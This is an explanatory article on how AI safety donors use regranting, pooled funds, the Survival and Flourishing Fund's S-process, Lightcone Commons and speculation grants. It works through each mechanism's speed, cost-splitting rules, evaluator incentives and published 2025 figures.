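# Regranting, speculation grants and pooled funds in AI safety

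## Why AI safety donors built faster ways to give

Donors who use regranting, speculation grants and pooled funds let other people decide where much of their money goes, and those people can often decide faster than a large foundation does. Donors worried about the risks of advanced AI have set up several such schemes since 2017. The schemes fund AI safety, which includes technical research on keeping AI under human control and policy work on how governments and companies should handle AI systems.

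Coefficient Giving, called Open Philanthropy until November 2025, dominates that field. It mainly gives away the fortune of Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and his wife Cari Tuna. Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026), a regularly updated digest of funders, puts Coefficient's AI safety giving in 2025 at $409 million, against $60 million for the next largest funder. Coefficient's procedure is therefore the natural baseline for judging whether other ways of giving are fast.

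### From first contact to payment

Suppose a researcher has just left a university job to test a new method for catching deceptive behaviour in AI models. She has no employer and a few weeks of savings, and she needs $50,000 within a month.

Coefficient Giving's *Grantmaking Process* describes five stages. In the first, sourcing, a staff member called the grant investigator usually finds the grantee, has a first conversation and writes a short note for senior colleagues. Coefficient also runs occasional open calls, but a researcher whom nobody there has met may wait a long time before the process starts. Next, the investigator asks what the work is, why it would matter, what could go wrong and what the applicant would do with more or less money. This investigation typically takes one to three months and about 20 hours of the applicant's time. Senior staff then read a longer write-up and approve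 or reject the grant, generally within a week or two.

After Coefficient decides to fund a project, the applicant still has to wait for the money. Coefficient generally recommends grants to a partner, such as the Good Ventures Foundation, which runs legal checks, formally approves the grant and pays it. In 2024 the median time from formal approval to payment was 22 days for an individual or an ordinary US nonprofit, 50 days for a US university and 76 days for a university abroad. The fifth stage, occasional check-ins on progress, comes after payment, so it doesn't add to the wait.

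Together, these steps take roughly two to four months from the day someone starts investigating the researcher. Most of that time goes into the investigation, and the sign-off by senior staff is the shortest step. The legal checks and payment take longer than the sign-off but almost never change the decision. More than 99.5% of the grants that Coefficient has conditionally approved went on to receive funding.

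The same institution has quicker routes. Certain senior staff hold a small pool for "discretionary" grants that skip the standard approval. According to an older version of the process page, from when the organisation was still Open Philanthropy, investigating a grant takes a week or less if the grant is small, urgent or for an organisation the staff know well. The researcher's request is both small and urgent, so she might qualify. But she would still wait more than a month, with a week for investigation, a week for sign-off and the 23 days that payment to an individual typically took in 2023.

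Foundations outside the field can be even harder for someone in her position to apply to. The MacArthur Foundation, a large general-purpose US funder, asks applicants for an annual budget and audited financial statements, and a person working alone has no audited statements to send. A programme officer then prepares an analysis for the leadership, and some grants also need the board's approval.

### Why the wait falls hardest on new projects

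An organisation with a year of expenses in the bank can apply early and keep working during a four-month review, but that review is too slow for a researcher who has to decide next month whether to take a job.

EA Funds runs several charitable funds connected with the effective altruism movement. In the August 2026 post that launched its Transformative AI Fund, it argues that applicants who cannot get money in time take a PhD place or a secure job instead, and that some projects that depend on a passing opportunity never happen. It says the prospect of months of uncertain fundraising also deters people from applying anywhere. EA Funds adds that a first grant of $25,000 often decides whether a pilot runs, and that many institutional funders do not make grants that small. Investigating a grant takes staff time whether it is for $25,000 or $5 million, so a foundation with limited staff has reason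 to prefer the larger one.

Waits also add up. Oliver Habryka, who has made grants for several funds in this field, described the problem in the 2023 launch post for Lightspeed Grants. If every application means weeks or months of uncertainty, someone with an idea has to wait once before running a small test and again before acting on a good result. With three-month waits, that is six months of waiting and perhaps six weeks of work. Habryka also described "donor-chicken", in which each donor holds back to see whether another will pay first. Two donors who are each willing to give the researcher $25,000 can leave her with nothing for months.

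The people making these arguments were raising money for fast funds. They explained how slow funding could stop projects, but didn't count the projects it had stopped. Their explanation is plausible, and individual cases fit it. In October 2023, according to the online funding platform Manifund, a grantmaker named Joel Becker paid $7,200 for five weeks of Rob Long's time so that Long could research AI consciousness instead of applying for jobs.

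### Other routes to the same $50,000

A pooled fund combines several donors' money, which a shared team or process then spends. Longview's *Join 2000 people donating through the ECF* describes a simple one, in which anyone can contribute and expert grantmakers choose the grants and can act on urgent ones within days. A researcher applies to the team, so no donor needs to have heard of her. How quickly she gets an answer depends on how much time the team has.

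Regranting means giving an individual, called a regrantor, a budget and letting that person choose the grants. The researcher needs to convince only one person, who may already know her work, and no committee compares her with other applicants. Some paperwork remains because the platform that holds the money has obligations as a charity. Manifold for Charity's *Process for selecting grantees*, for example, requires the grantee to sign an agreement to use the grant only for charitable purposes.

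A speculation grant also needs only one person's approval, but it is tied to a later funding round in which a funder's evaluators judge many applications together. Suppose a Speculator, who has a budget for these early grants, gives a researcher $50,000 now. If the evaluators later recommend $120,000 for her project, she receives the remaining $70,000. If they recommend nothing, she keeps the $50,000.

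All of these can make grants faster than the foundation. The value of that speed depends on what the money funds, and three more terms help explain this.

A funder's bar is the lowest expected value per dollar at which it will still make a grant. Suppose the researcher asks for $50,000, and an evaluator thinks she has a one-in-ten chance of a result worth $1 million to the funder. The expected value is $100,000, or two dollars for each dollar spent. A funder with a bar of 1.5 would make the grant and a funder with a bar of 3 would turn her down, even if they agreed about her prospects.

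Throughput is the amount of money delivered to projects per unit of time. A regrantor who makes ten grants of $50,000 in a month has a throughput of $500,000 a month, however good or bad the grants are.

Useful throughput counts only the money that clears a stated bar and that nobody else would have supplied as soon. If three of those ten grants fall below the bar, and another funder would have paid four of the others just as quickly, three grants remain and the useful throughput is $150,000. The bar has to be stated because a stricter funder will get a smaller number from the same ten grants. If the foundation would have paid the researcher in month four, a grant in month one still counts, but its benefit is that she gets the money three months sooner.

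### Who set up what, 2017 to 2026

- 2017: The Centre for Effective Altruism, a charity that supports the effective altruism movement, started the Long-Term Future Fund, with donors paying in and a small group of fund managers choosing the grants.
- 2019: Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, began paying for grants through the Survival and Flourishing Fund, on the recommendation of a changing panel of evaluators.
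- 2020: The economist Tyler Cowen and Patrick Collison, co-founder of the payments company Stripe, started Fast Grants for COVID-19 research rather than AI, with private donors paying and a panel of scientists deciding.
- 2022: The FTX Future Fund spent money from Sam Bankman-Fried's cryptocurrency exchange, with its own staff and a set of outside regrantors deciding, until the exchange collapsed that November.
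- 2023: Austin Chen founded Manifund, where donors pay for the budgets and regrantors decide how to use them.
- 2023: Lightcone Infrastructure, the organisation behind the web forum LessWrong, launched Lightspeed Grants in June, with Tallinn as the main funder and about five evaluators assessing applications.
- 2026: Habryka, who runs Lightcone Infrastructure, launched Lightcone Commons in July, where Tallinn, Moskovitz and several smaller funders pay, and each decides which evaluators to follow, if any.
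- 2026: EA Funds replaced the Long-Term Future Fund with the Transformative AI Fund in August, with donors paying on top of a seed grant and a full-time team under Lowe Lundin deciding.

Several of the entries on this list share funders or grantmakers. Three entries involve Tallinn's money. Habryka made grants for the Long-Term Future Fund and the Survival and Flourishing Fund before launching two schemes of his own. Lundin is also an evaluator for Lightcone Commons, as is Caleb Parikh, who led the Long-Term Future Fund and now advises its successor. The Survival and Flourishing Fund became a pooled fund in the strict sense only in 2026, when Moskovitz joined Tallinn as its second funder.

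### The money donors expected in 2026

For most of this history, these schemes were secondary to Coefficient. In 2026, donors and grantmakers began to expect more money than any existing foundation had the staff to handle, mostly from people who own shares in AI companies.

Anthropic, the company that makes the AI model Claude, is the main source of this money. In March, Transformer's *Anthropic employees say they'll give away billions. Where will it go?* reported that the company had let current and former staff sell up to $6 billion of shares. Its seven co-founders had promised to give away 80% of their wealth, a promise Transformer valued at about $37.8 billion. Anthropic went public in November at a valuation of about $1.5 trillion, which made the same promise worth $112 billion at the offer price. *'Voluntary, revocable'* (Canelakes, 2026) cites an estimate by the news site TechCrunch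 that employees have pledged about $23 billion more in stock, and that the company's matching scheme would add roughly $53 billion at $95 a share.

Very little of this money is available yet. Pollard (2026) reports in *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall* that most holders cannot sell for up to 180 days, and that many of the 5,300 employees cannot sell or give away most of their shares until spring 2027. The share price had slipped below $88 within three trading days. Much of the money may then go into donor-advised funds, charitable accounts that have no annual payout requirement. The co-founders' promises are not legally binding. OpenAI's staff may add to this money later. The company let them donate shares again in November 2025, according to HR Grapevine's *OpenAI (finally) resumes program allowing staff to donate equity to charity* (2025). In June 2026 it filed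 confidentially to go public but had not settled on a date, Inside Philanthropy reported.

The most widely quoted forecast comes from Nan Ransohoff of Stripe, who estimated in May that AI wealth could add $37 billion to $100 billion a year in intended giving. The estimate assumes a generous rate of giving. In Asterisk's *What should we do about all this AI money?*, one participant points out that the wealthy have tended to give away 1% to 1.5% of their wealth a year, compared with about 10% in Ransohoff's figures, but also thinks the forecast could be far too low. *What if the third wave is a puddle*, a sceptical essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, cites a historical rate of 1.2% for the very rich. At 1.5%, Ransohoff's lower figure would be about $5.5 billion a year. Even that is more than ten times what Coefficient gave to AI safety in 2025, although some of it will go to global health,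 animal welfare and politics.

Giving away money on that scale requires people to choose the grants and organisations to spend them. Manifund argues that a foundation struggles to grow quickly because it has to hire, train and trust new staff, and that giving a budget to another capable person is much easier. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Introducing Lightcone Commons* (2026), expects that busy new donors, left to themselves, will back safe and familiar choices, miss small or odd opportunities, and often hold the money for years. Both have a financial interest in persuading donors. Manifund asks donors for 5% towards its running costs. Lightcone Commons charges a fee of 5% on top of grants and gives two-fifths of that fee to its evaluators, who include Mowshowitz.

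Suppose a regrantor pays the researcher in her second week. Supporters of the faster schemes would say her project is already under way, when the foundation would have funded it in month four or lost her to a job offer. Critics would say the project skipped the questions a foundation would have asked, and they would want to know how many better-informed funders had already turned it down. Each side will be right about some grants. They disagree about whether most of the money has gone to good work that started sooner or to weak work that a slower process would have refused.

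## How the S-process turns several evaluators' judgements into grants

The S-process lets several evaluators divide a donor's money without agreeing on which projects deserve it. Each evaluator estimates how much good each applicant would do with additional money. The donor estimates how much good each evaluator would do with additional money to allocate, and a program calculates the grants from these estimates. The Survival and Flourishing Fund uses the S-process in its rounds for Jaan Tallinn, and Lightcone Commons offers a version to anyone who gives away at least $100,000 a year.

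The "S" stands for "simulation". According to the Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement*, Tallinn and the evaluators can try out many ways of dividing the money before they settle on one. The twelve evaluators in 2025, whom the fund calls Recommenders, included Zvi Mowshowitz, the podcaster Nathan Labenz and Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a long-established AI safety nonprofit. Three stayed anonymous.

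### From application to curve

The researcher who wants $50,000 to test a method for catching deceptive AI models had to apply for the main round of 2026 by 22 April. She first had to find a fiscal sponsor, a charity that receives the grant on her behalf, because the Survival and Flourishing Fund can't recommend money to an individual without one. She also needed a Speculator to approve a small early grant, which guarantees an application a place in the round. An evaluator can "whitelist" an application that has no such grant, but more than 95% of the applications that evaluators assessed in past rounds had one.

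Evaluators often know the applicants, and some work for them. Soares, who works for MIRI, was one of the six evaluators in the main group in 2025, when the fund recommended $1.6 million for MIRI. Someone in that position would normally declare the conflict and leave the application to others. The fund's account of how it set the 2025 amounts doesn't describe a rule requiring this. The outcome is consistent with such a rule, since only $46,000 of MIRI's money came through Soares's group.

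About 200 applications reached the evaluators in 2026. *SFF is very suboptimal* (2026), an essay by Zach Stein-Perlman, one of those evaluators, describes how they were reviewed. Each evaluator skimmed every application and scored it from 0 to 4 for how much they wanted to investigate it. They then claimed applications to read more closely, and each had to enter evaluations for at least 50. With twelve evaluators, that makes a minimum of 600 evaluations, or about three per application. The researcher's grant would therefore depend on a handful of people, and most of the panel would only have skimmed her proposal.

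After investigating an application, an evaluator draws a marginal value function rather than proposing a sum. This is a curve showing how much good each further dollar to that applicant would do. For example, a researcher's first $50,000 might be worth a great deal because it lets her do the work at all, while another $50,000 might buy computing time that she could manage without.

Suppose an evaluator thinks the first dollar to project A would do 10 units of good, and that this value falls steadily to zero at $200,000. The first dollar to project B would do 6 units, falling steadily to zero at $300,000. If the evaluator has $150,000 to give, the program puts the first $80,000 into A, where the next dollar would then also do 6 units of good. It divides the remaining $70,000 between the two projects, keeping the value of the next dollar equal at both. A ends with $100,000 and B with $50,000,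 and one more dollar would do 5 units of good at either. By the evaluator's figures, any other division of the $150,000 would do less good.

Curves take more work than scores, but they still apply when the budget changes, and evaluators don't learn their budgets until the end of the round. If the evaluator turned out to have $220,000, the same two curves would give $120,000 to A and $100,000 to B.

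After drawing their first curves and before finalizing them, the evaluators meet to debate. They choose topics by approval voting, in which each person marks every topic they think is worth discussing, and the group starts with the topics that get the most marks. According to an earlier announcement from the Survival and Flourishing Fund, evaluators keep updating the simulation with their new opinions until the end of the last meeting, when their inputs become final.

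### How the program divides the money

Tallinn draws the same kind of curve for each evaluator. Suppose he has $500,000 to delegate to two evaluators, Alice and Bob. He thinks the first dollar would do 5 units of good if Alice directed it and 4 if Bob did, and he lowers each value by one unit for every $100,000 that evaluator receives. Alice gets the first $100,000, after which another dollar would do equal good with either of them. They split the remaining $400,000 equally, so Alice directs $300,000 in total and Bob $200,000.

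The program then simulates spending these budgets. As Mowshowitz describes it, the evaluators take turns giving to whichever remaining opportunity they value most. Each evaluator's giving affects what the others do next. If Alice has already put $50,000 into a project, Bob's next dollar there would be the project's 50,001st, and he may prefer to spend it elsewhere.

Tallinn sees the result and can adjust the amounts before the fund announces them. A few recommendations may still fall through afterwards because paying them would take him too much time or trouble. He keeps control throughout and can give an evaluator a large budget one year and almost nothing the next. A donor who sets up a foundation, by contrast, hands power to staff who may come to want different things. Stein-Perlman, who is critical of most of the process, credits it with avoiding this loss of control.

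### Why one enthusiast is enough

Suppose six evaluators have $500,000 each. Five of them think the researcher's method is hopeless and draw a flat line at zero, while the sixth thinks it is the best idea among the applications. The researcher would lose a vote five to one. In the S-process, the sixth evaluator's money goes to the researcher first, and she gets her $50,000. The other five can try to change the sixth evaluator's mind in the meetings, but their zeros don't lower that evaluator's curve.

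A project needs one evaluator who believes in it and a funder who trusts that evaluator's judgement. If Tallinn thinks little of the evaluator's judgement, the evaluator has no budget to direct to the project, and Tallinn can also reject it when he makes his final adjustments.

The fund balances this with a simulated evaluator, the Synthetic Mean Recommender, whose curves average those of all the real evaluators, with each person given equal influence. If the enthusiast values the researcher's first dollar at 12 units and the other five evaluators value it at zero, the average is 2. The Synthetic Mean would therefore fund a rival project first if all six valued it at 5. Tallinn can delegate money to the Synthetic Mean as he can to a person, and in 2025 it accounted for $3.58 million of the $34.33 million recommended.

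The S-process gives most of its money to projects that individual evaluators strongly favour and a small share to projects that evaluators agree on. A committee that averaged its members' scores would do the reverse. Anyone who thinks the best projects look bad to most informed people should prefer the S-process, but it also makes it easier for a project to get funded when five people have correctly identified it as bad.

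### Tracks, and how far they disagree

Since 2024 the fund has run two smaller groups of evaluators beside its Main Track. Evaluators in the Freedom Track look for ways to stop AI from concentrating authority, and those in the Fairness Track look for ways to use AI to help people who have little power. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *Freedom and Fairness Tracks* (2026) explains that the tracks are separate because each value tends to belong to the left or the right in current politics, so a panel that looked for bipartisan agreement might support neither. Each of the two tracks therefore has three evaluators who hold its value.

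Applicants can flag a proposal for a special track, but every evaluator can fund any eligible applicant. For 2025, the fund had estimated that the Freedom Track and the Fairness Track would each direct between $2 million and $4 million. The three Freedom evaluators directed $13.99 million, nearly as much as the six on the Main Track, who directed $14.97 million. The Fairness evaluators directed $1.8 million. Proposals flagged for freedom received $11.82 million in total, so at least $2.17 million from the Freedom evaluators went to projects without that flag. The fund acknowledged that so much funding across tracks had made the labels less meaningful.

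In 2026 it added separate rounds for climate change, animal welfare and human self-enhancement, each with its own evaluators and an estimated $2 million to $4 million from Tallinn. The main panel doesn't evaluate proposals in these rounds.

The published results for 2025 break down each recommendation by track. These six applicants show how much the breakdown can vary.

| Applicant | Main | Freedom | Fairness | Synthetic Mean | Total |
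|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| MIRI | $46,000 | $1,561,000 | $0 | $0 | $1,607,000 |
| SecureDNA (screening of DNA orders) | $1,423,000 | $77,000 | $0 | $0 | $1,500,000 |
| PIBBSS (AI safety research) | $12,000 | $1,002,000 | $0 | $0 | $1,014,000 |
| Palisade Research (AI risk research) | $477,000 | $441,000 | $0 | $216,000 | $1,133,000 |
| FAR AI (AI safety research) | $63,000 | $10,000 | $170,000 | $676,000 | $919,000 |
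| Centre for the Governance of AI | $0 | $7,000 | $318,000 | $431,000 | $756,000 |

*Rows may not add up exactly because the fund rounded its figures.*

PIBBSS got 99% of its recommendation from the Freedom Track. If the Main Track evaluators had been the only judges and had spent the same amounts, it would have received $12,000 instead of about $1 million. By contrast, no track gave FAR AI more than $170,000, but it received $676,000 from the Synthetic Mean, as one would expect for an applicant that many evaluators liked moderately and few put at the top.

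Of the table's 88 recommendations, 33 drew money from only one of the three tracks and nine drew from all three. The largest of the 33 was $754,000 for SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, all from the Main Track.

These figures probably overstate the disagreement. A zero can mean that a track's evaluators saw no value in a project, that other evaluators had already given it as much as the track's evaluators wanted it to have, or that the track's evaluators had spent their budgets on projects they liked more. Conflicts of interest may explain part of MIRI's row. The table groups evaluators together, so nobody outside the fund can tell whether one Freedom Track evaluator or three strongly favoured PIBBSS.

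### Matching pledges

In 2025 the fund introduced matching pledges, in which Tallinn promises to match outside donations to an applicant at a set rate, up to a limit. If the limit is $300,000, an applicant has to raise $100,000 elsewhere to collect all of it at a rate of 3, or $600,000 at a rate of 0.5. The fund hopes the pledges will attract other donors and make applicants less dependent on one source.

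Applicants can choose to receive part of their money as pledges, and many did. Pledges made up $9.71 million of the 2025 recommendations, more than a quarter of the total. MIRI's recommendation of $1,607,000, the largest in the Freedom column, included $1,392,000 in pledges, so most of it depended on what MIRI could raise from others.

Accepting a pledge also raised an applicant's evaluation, because the algorithm counted the outside donations as part of what Tallinn's money would achieve. At a rate of 1, a $300,000 pledge appears to buy $600,000 of work. That is correct if the outside donors give only because of the match, but if they would have given the same $300,000 anyway, the pledge buys $300,000 of work, half what the algorithm counted. One applicant for a matching pledge commented on the Lightcone Commons launch post that much of the matching wasn't really additional.

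### The evaluators' complaints in 2026

Stein-Perlman published his essay in July 2026, after he had served on the Main Track and before Tallinn had decided that year's grants. He guessed that the fund's grants achieve over half the value a better system could get from the same budget. He thought the fund could gain the rest with little effort, but doubted it would try.

Stein-Perlman's first complaint was that evaluators had too little time. The fund had told them to expect 30 hours of work. Fifty evaluations in that time would allow 36 minutes each, with no time for meetings or skimming the other applications. The fund allowed one hour for a first look at 150 to 200 applications, or around 20 seconds each. The applications were so long that he doesn't think he read any in full, and evaluators often relied on AI summaries. He would have preferred applications short enough that people actually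 read them. The custom software was hard to navigate and sometimes lost his notes.

His complaint about the curves is more damaging, because the algorithm receives evaluators' opinions only through the curves. One experienced evaluator had drawn curves that gave no value to funding beyond $1.7 million for any applicant, and changed some of them after Stein-Perlman objected. The limit was too high to affect most applicants. In 2025, only the AI Futures Project received a recommendation above it, at $2,035,000. But Stein-Perlman thought most mistakes of this kind were subtler. He suspected that several evaluators had left the settings for matching pledges at their defaults, partly because the fund explained the details only at the end. He also thought evaluators gave too little thought to how long an applicant's existing money would last and whether Good Ventures would have funded the project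 anyway.

The head of Survival and Flourishing Corp, the company that runs the fund, replied with a list of corrections. Staff had assigned the confusing short names that Stein-Perlman blamed on AI. Evaluators did have a tool for dividing up the work. The bug that made the skimming task impossible to finish had affected three proposals, and staff fixed it within a day of hearing about it. A log of every edit showed that the software had reverted one of Stein-Perlman's notes to an earlier version and cut three others short, and all four were recoverable. The head also defended the length of the form, arguing that an easier one would attract a larger number of careless applications, which would compete for attention with the careful ones.

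The reply also said that the number of proposals had grown from about 120 in 2025 to about 200, while the required workload was otherwise the same. That supports the complaint about time, but the reply didn't address the curves.

Two other evaluators from the round backed Stein-Perlman. One endorsed the whole post, but suspected that the $1.7 million limit was their own and said it had made more sense in context. Mowshowitz, who was taking part for the fourth time, called the specific criticisms valid. He has regularly spent more than the 30 hours, sometimes several times as much, and still felt short of time in 2026 even though he already knew many of the applicants. He wrote that nobody could keep track of all the applications, which numbered over 200, and that the process "was clearly breaking down". He also reported better tools and much better projects to fund than in earlier years,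 and he still viewed the fund positively overall.

The shortage of time is well established, since three evaluators reported it and the operator's figures are consistent with it. The evidence that curves misstated evaluators' views is weaker, consisting of one example, which the evaluator who probably drew it partly defends, and Stein-Perlman's impression of the rest. Still, evaluators with little training and about half an hour per application are likely to draw some poor curves, and the program converts every curve into exact dollar figures, regardless of how carefully it was drawn.

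### How Lightcone Commons splits a bill

Oliver Habryka's team at Lightcone Infrastructure helped build the Survival and Flourishing Fund's software. The team also ran Lightspeed Grants in 2023. According to *Launching Lightspeed Grants*, it chose evaluators for their general reasoning ability and their contacts among applicants and referees. The Survival and Flourishing Fund later included $9.62 million of Lightspeed's recommendations in one of its announcements.

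Both schemes relied mainly on Tallinn, whereas Lightcone Commons has to divide costs among many funders. Its launch post describes how. Each funder gives the platform a funding order, which states what they would fund first, up to what amount, and what they would fund next. When two funders want to fund the same project, they split its cost in proportion to how much each is giving away.

Suppose Alice directs $300,000 and Bob directs $200,000. Alice wants project X to get $150,000, and Bob wants it to get $100,000. They agree on the first $100,000, so they split it in proportion to the money they direct. Alice pays $60,000 and Bob pays $40,000. Only Alice wants X to get the other $50,000, so she pays all of it.

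| Part of project X's budget | Alice pays | Bob pays |
|---|---:|---:|
| First $100,000 | $60,000 | $40,000 |
| Last $50,000 | $50,000 | $0 |
| Total | $110,000 | $40,000 |

Alice has $190,000 left for the next items on her list, which is $40,000 more than she would have if Bob had ignored the project. Bob has $160,000 left.

The same rule determines how much each funder gives an evaluator to direct. If one funder with $10 million and another with $5 million both want Alice to direct $300,000, the larger funder supplies $200,000 and the smaller one $100,000. Funders can also skip the evaluators and rank projects themselves. Habryka suggests that funders spend 50 hours to do this properly, about 10 hours if they are choosing among unfamiliar evaluators, and two or three hours if they bring an evaluator they trust.

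The rule is meant to reduce donor-chicken, but donors can still be tempted to let someone else pay. If Bob leaves project X off his list, Alice pays the full $150,000, X gets the same amount as before, and Bob saves $40,000. Mowshowitz accepts that people could game the system in ways like this but thinks everyone would notice. By default, all funders and evaluators can see one another's funding orders, so Bob would have to explain why a project he had praised was missing. This should discourage gaming while the participants know each other and expect to meet again next quarter, but it is less certain to work with dozens of new donors who keep to themselves.

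At the end of a round, every funder must approve the final division. If one of them changes a budget, the others can respond, and if they keep making changes without reaching agreement, Habryka will arrange a compromise or remove a funder. Any funder who then fails to pay within two months can't take part again.

### What changed for applicants and evaluators

Several of Habryka's changes deal with problems that Stein-Perlman had described a few weeks earlier. Evaluators don't have to look at every application, attend meetings or talk to each other, though Habryka expects funders to send less money through those who stay silent. The form has four required parts, which cover the work, the use of the money, the people and the logistics. Applicants can edit it after submitting it. They no longer need an early grant from a Speculator to get equal consideration. The software doesn't boost matching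 pledges, and evaluators judge for themselves whether a match would bring in money that wouldn't otherwise come.

The researcher would find this much easier. Lightcone Commons will arrange fiscal sponsorship for an individual whose work qualifies as charitable, so she doesn't need to find a sponsor first. If she has recently applied to the Long-Term Future Fund or Manifund, the platform may already have her application. Evaluators can also recommend people who never applied.

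But she loses one protection. As Habryka understands it, at least one evaluator investigates every application in a Survival and Flourishing Fund round, while Lightcone Commons doesn't require this. Its staff read each application when it arrives, give it one to five stars and attach a score from Pangram, a tool that detects AI-written text. An evaluator with hundreds of applications and no duty to open them will probably start with the highest-rated ones. One reader of the launch post asked whether this would let staff direct the money by their own criteria, and it could, even if they only mean to help with sorting.

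Evaluators at least get a more realistic estimate of the work. Habryka tells new ones to expect 40 to 50 hours at the start and another 20 to 30 each quarter, and calls this a lower bound. In return, they can build on their earlier judgements instead of starting again every year. This may help address Stein-Perlman's complaint that nobody at the older fund follows an applicant from one year to the next.

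Evaluators are also paid in proportion to how much money funders give on their advice. On $300,000 of grants, the evaluator gets $6,000 of the 5% fee and the platform gets $9,000. Habryka lowers the rates for very large donors, but charges the platform's 3% even to funders who send the money themselves. Lightcone Commons' *The commons without the tragedy* says that evaluators will earn somewhat less than they would in industry but more than in almost any other nonprofit work. Paying evaluators should make it easier to recruit good ones. It also rewards them for persuading funders, who may take years to find out whether the advice was any good.

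The platform has no Freedom or Fairness Track because Habryka thinks neutral infrastructure shouldn't choose such themes, but sponsors can add their own. For example, the nonprofit Ought funds an entrance to Lightcone Commons called *Apply via the Epistemics Fund*. Applications submitted there also enter the standard round.

Conflicts of interest remain a problem. The first evaluators included Habryka, Soares and Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded MIRI. Young (2026), in *What concrete mistakes did we/people make around FTX regranting?*, wants more robust reporting of conflicts. He suggests letting people bet on whether a given Lightcone Commons evaluator will fail to declare a conflict that later proves important. According to Lightcone Commons' *Apply for funding*, evaluators may publish their funding orders and how much of each recommendation the round filled. If they do, outsiders can check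 who backed which project, which they can't do with the older fund's table of tracks.

### The first round

In July Habryka expected the first round to distribute $15 million to $25 million. The contributions on his tentative list of funders totaled about $24 million. Tallinn had offered $10 million if others put in the same amount, and Dustin Moskovitz had offered about $5 million. Two anonymous donors had offered at least $3 million and $2 million. The Long-Term Future Fund and the AI Risk Mitigation Fund were each to contribute about $2 million, and two individuals about $300,000 between them. If the round moved $20 million, the standard fees would come to $1 million, including $400,000 for evaluators.

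Those were forecasts, and any funder could still withdraw. Applications closed on 23 August, and recommendations were due around 23 October. By mid-November Lightcone Commons had decided the grants and published a report about them on its website.

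## How speculation grants pay first and are judged later

The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) takes six to eight months from announcing a round to announcing its recommendations. Some applicants can't wait that long, so since 2022 SFF has let individuals, called Speculators, approve grants by themselves at any time of year. The program started with about 20 volunteers and $4 million, according to SFF's *Ongoing Speculation Grant Announcement*. By February 2025, it had about 40 Speculators with roughly $20 million between them, or about $500,000 each, according to *SFF’s Speculation Grants Program*. All of the money comes from Jaan Tallinn.

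Applicants submit the full application, which the round's evaluators will read later. A Speculator can approve a grant within about a week, and most applicants hear back within a month, but Speculators have no fixed deadline. After approval, a charity usually gets its money in about 20 business days, though legal checks can add one to three months.

When the round ends, an applicant with a speculation grant receives any amount by which its recommendation exceeds that grant. In 2025 the AI Policy Institute had a speculation grant of $200,000 and then a recommendation of $1,635,000, so it was due another $1,435,000. The Vitalism Charity Project had a speculation grant of $340,000 and a recommendation of $220,000, so it was due nothing more but kept the $340,000.

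The second payment can come with conditions that the early grant didn't have. METR, which tests AI models for dangerous abilities, received $120,000 early and was later recommended for $548,000 in total. The remaining $428,000 was a matching pledge, so METR had to raise the same amount elsewhere to collect all of it.

### How the round resets a Speculator's budget

A Speculator's budget is an entry in the fund's spreadsheet that records how far the fund plans to follow that person's suggestions. Speculators never hold the money themselves. In the fund's example, a Speculator called Alice has a budget of $200,000 and recommends $50,000 for the Beta Institute. Her budget falls to $150,000, and the fund makes a note to deduct $50,000 from whatever the round recommends for the institute. The fund also opens an impact future, an entry that will add to Alice's budget once the evaluators judge the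 grant.

To work out how much to add, the fund runs the S-process program again in a special mode. The best dollar that Tallinn gives in the round counts as $1, and every other dollar counts as a fraction of that, according to the evaluators' curves. Adding up these fractions across the $50,000 gives the grant's first-dollar value. The fund then applies two formulas:

- settlement value = first-dollar value × (settlement budget ÷ total first-dollar value of all the speculation grants)
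- new budget = old budget − grant + settlement value

In the fund's example, the Beta Institute's $50,000 grant is worth $33,000 on the evaluators' curves, so an average dollar of the grant did about two-thirds as much good as the best dollar in the round. Tallinn chooses the settlement budget for each round, and here he sets it at three times the total first-dollar value. The grant therefore settles at 3 × $33,000 = $99,000, and Alice ends with $200,000 − $50,000 + $99,000 = $249,000.

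Her gain depends heavily on that multiplier of three. She would have broken even at about 1.5. At 1.2, the same grant with the same rating would have returned $39,600 and left her with $189,600. A Speculator can therefore make a grant that the evaluators like and still lose budget if Tallinn wants a smaller scheme that year. The total available to Speculators grows when the settlement budget is larger than the sum they gave away, and shrinks when it is smaller. These rules don't bind Tallinn or the fund, and the fund warns that it may change them if it notices problems.

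Of the nine people the fund named as evaluators in 2025, five, including Nate Soares and Zvi Mowshowitz, were also on its published list of Speculators. When the program values an evaluator's own speculation grants, it removes her curves, so she can't raise her budget by scoring those grants highly. She can still argue for them in the meetings, where the other evaluators may adjust their curves.

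Recusal also doesn't stop the program from using Alice's curves to value other people's grants. Suppose she and Bob each made one grant with a first-dollar value of $33,000, and Tallinn fixes the settlement budget at $198,000. Each would get $99,000. If Alice's low opinion of Bob's grant lowers its value to $22,000, she would get $118,800 and Bob would get $79,200. The effect would be much smaller in a real round with dozens of grants, and there is no evidence that anyone has tried to exploit it.

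### What the formula rewards

A Speculator who wants a larger budget has to predict what the evaluators will like. This incentive is useful if the evaluators are good judges. If they are wrong about a project, then under the formula a Speculator who shares their mistake gains budget, while one who judged the project correctly loses it. The fund also brings in new evaluators for each round, so the preferences that Speculators have to predict change.

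The formula doesn't measure what a project achieved. The evaluators judge the project months after the early grant, when a year-long research project might have a few preliminary results, so they are mostly giving a second opinion on the same plan. The impact future then settles permanently, and the Survival and Flourishing Fund says that in general it "does not track grantee activity after a grant". Alice keeps her $249,000 even if the Beta Institute collapses a year later, and she gets nothing extra if it makes a breakthrough that the evaluators didn't foresee.

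The evaluators may also rush their second opinion, as *SFF is very suboptimal* complained, and their curves change Alice's budget whether or not they drew them carefully.

The formula also limits Alice's loss on a grant to the amount she gave, so a grant the evaluators consider dangerous reduces her budget no more than one they consider useless. A Speculator who cared only about her budget would give too little weight to the chance that a project backfires.

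Alice may not care much about her budget, since she isn't paid from it and the fund explicitly allows her to spend some or all of it on projects that the round's evaluators are unlikely to value. If she thinks they have a blind spot, she can keep funding projects they dislike until her budget runs out. This lets her support good projects that the evaluators would undervalue, and the budget limits the damage if she is wrong. Her reputation is another reason to choose carefully, because the fund warns that a poor evaluation can hurt both the Speculator and the grantee.

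### The early grant as an entry ticket

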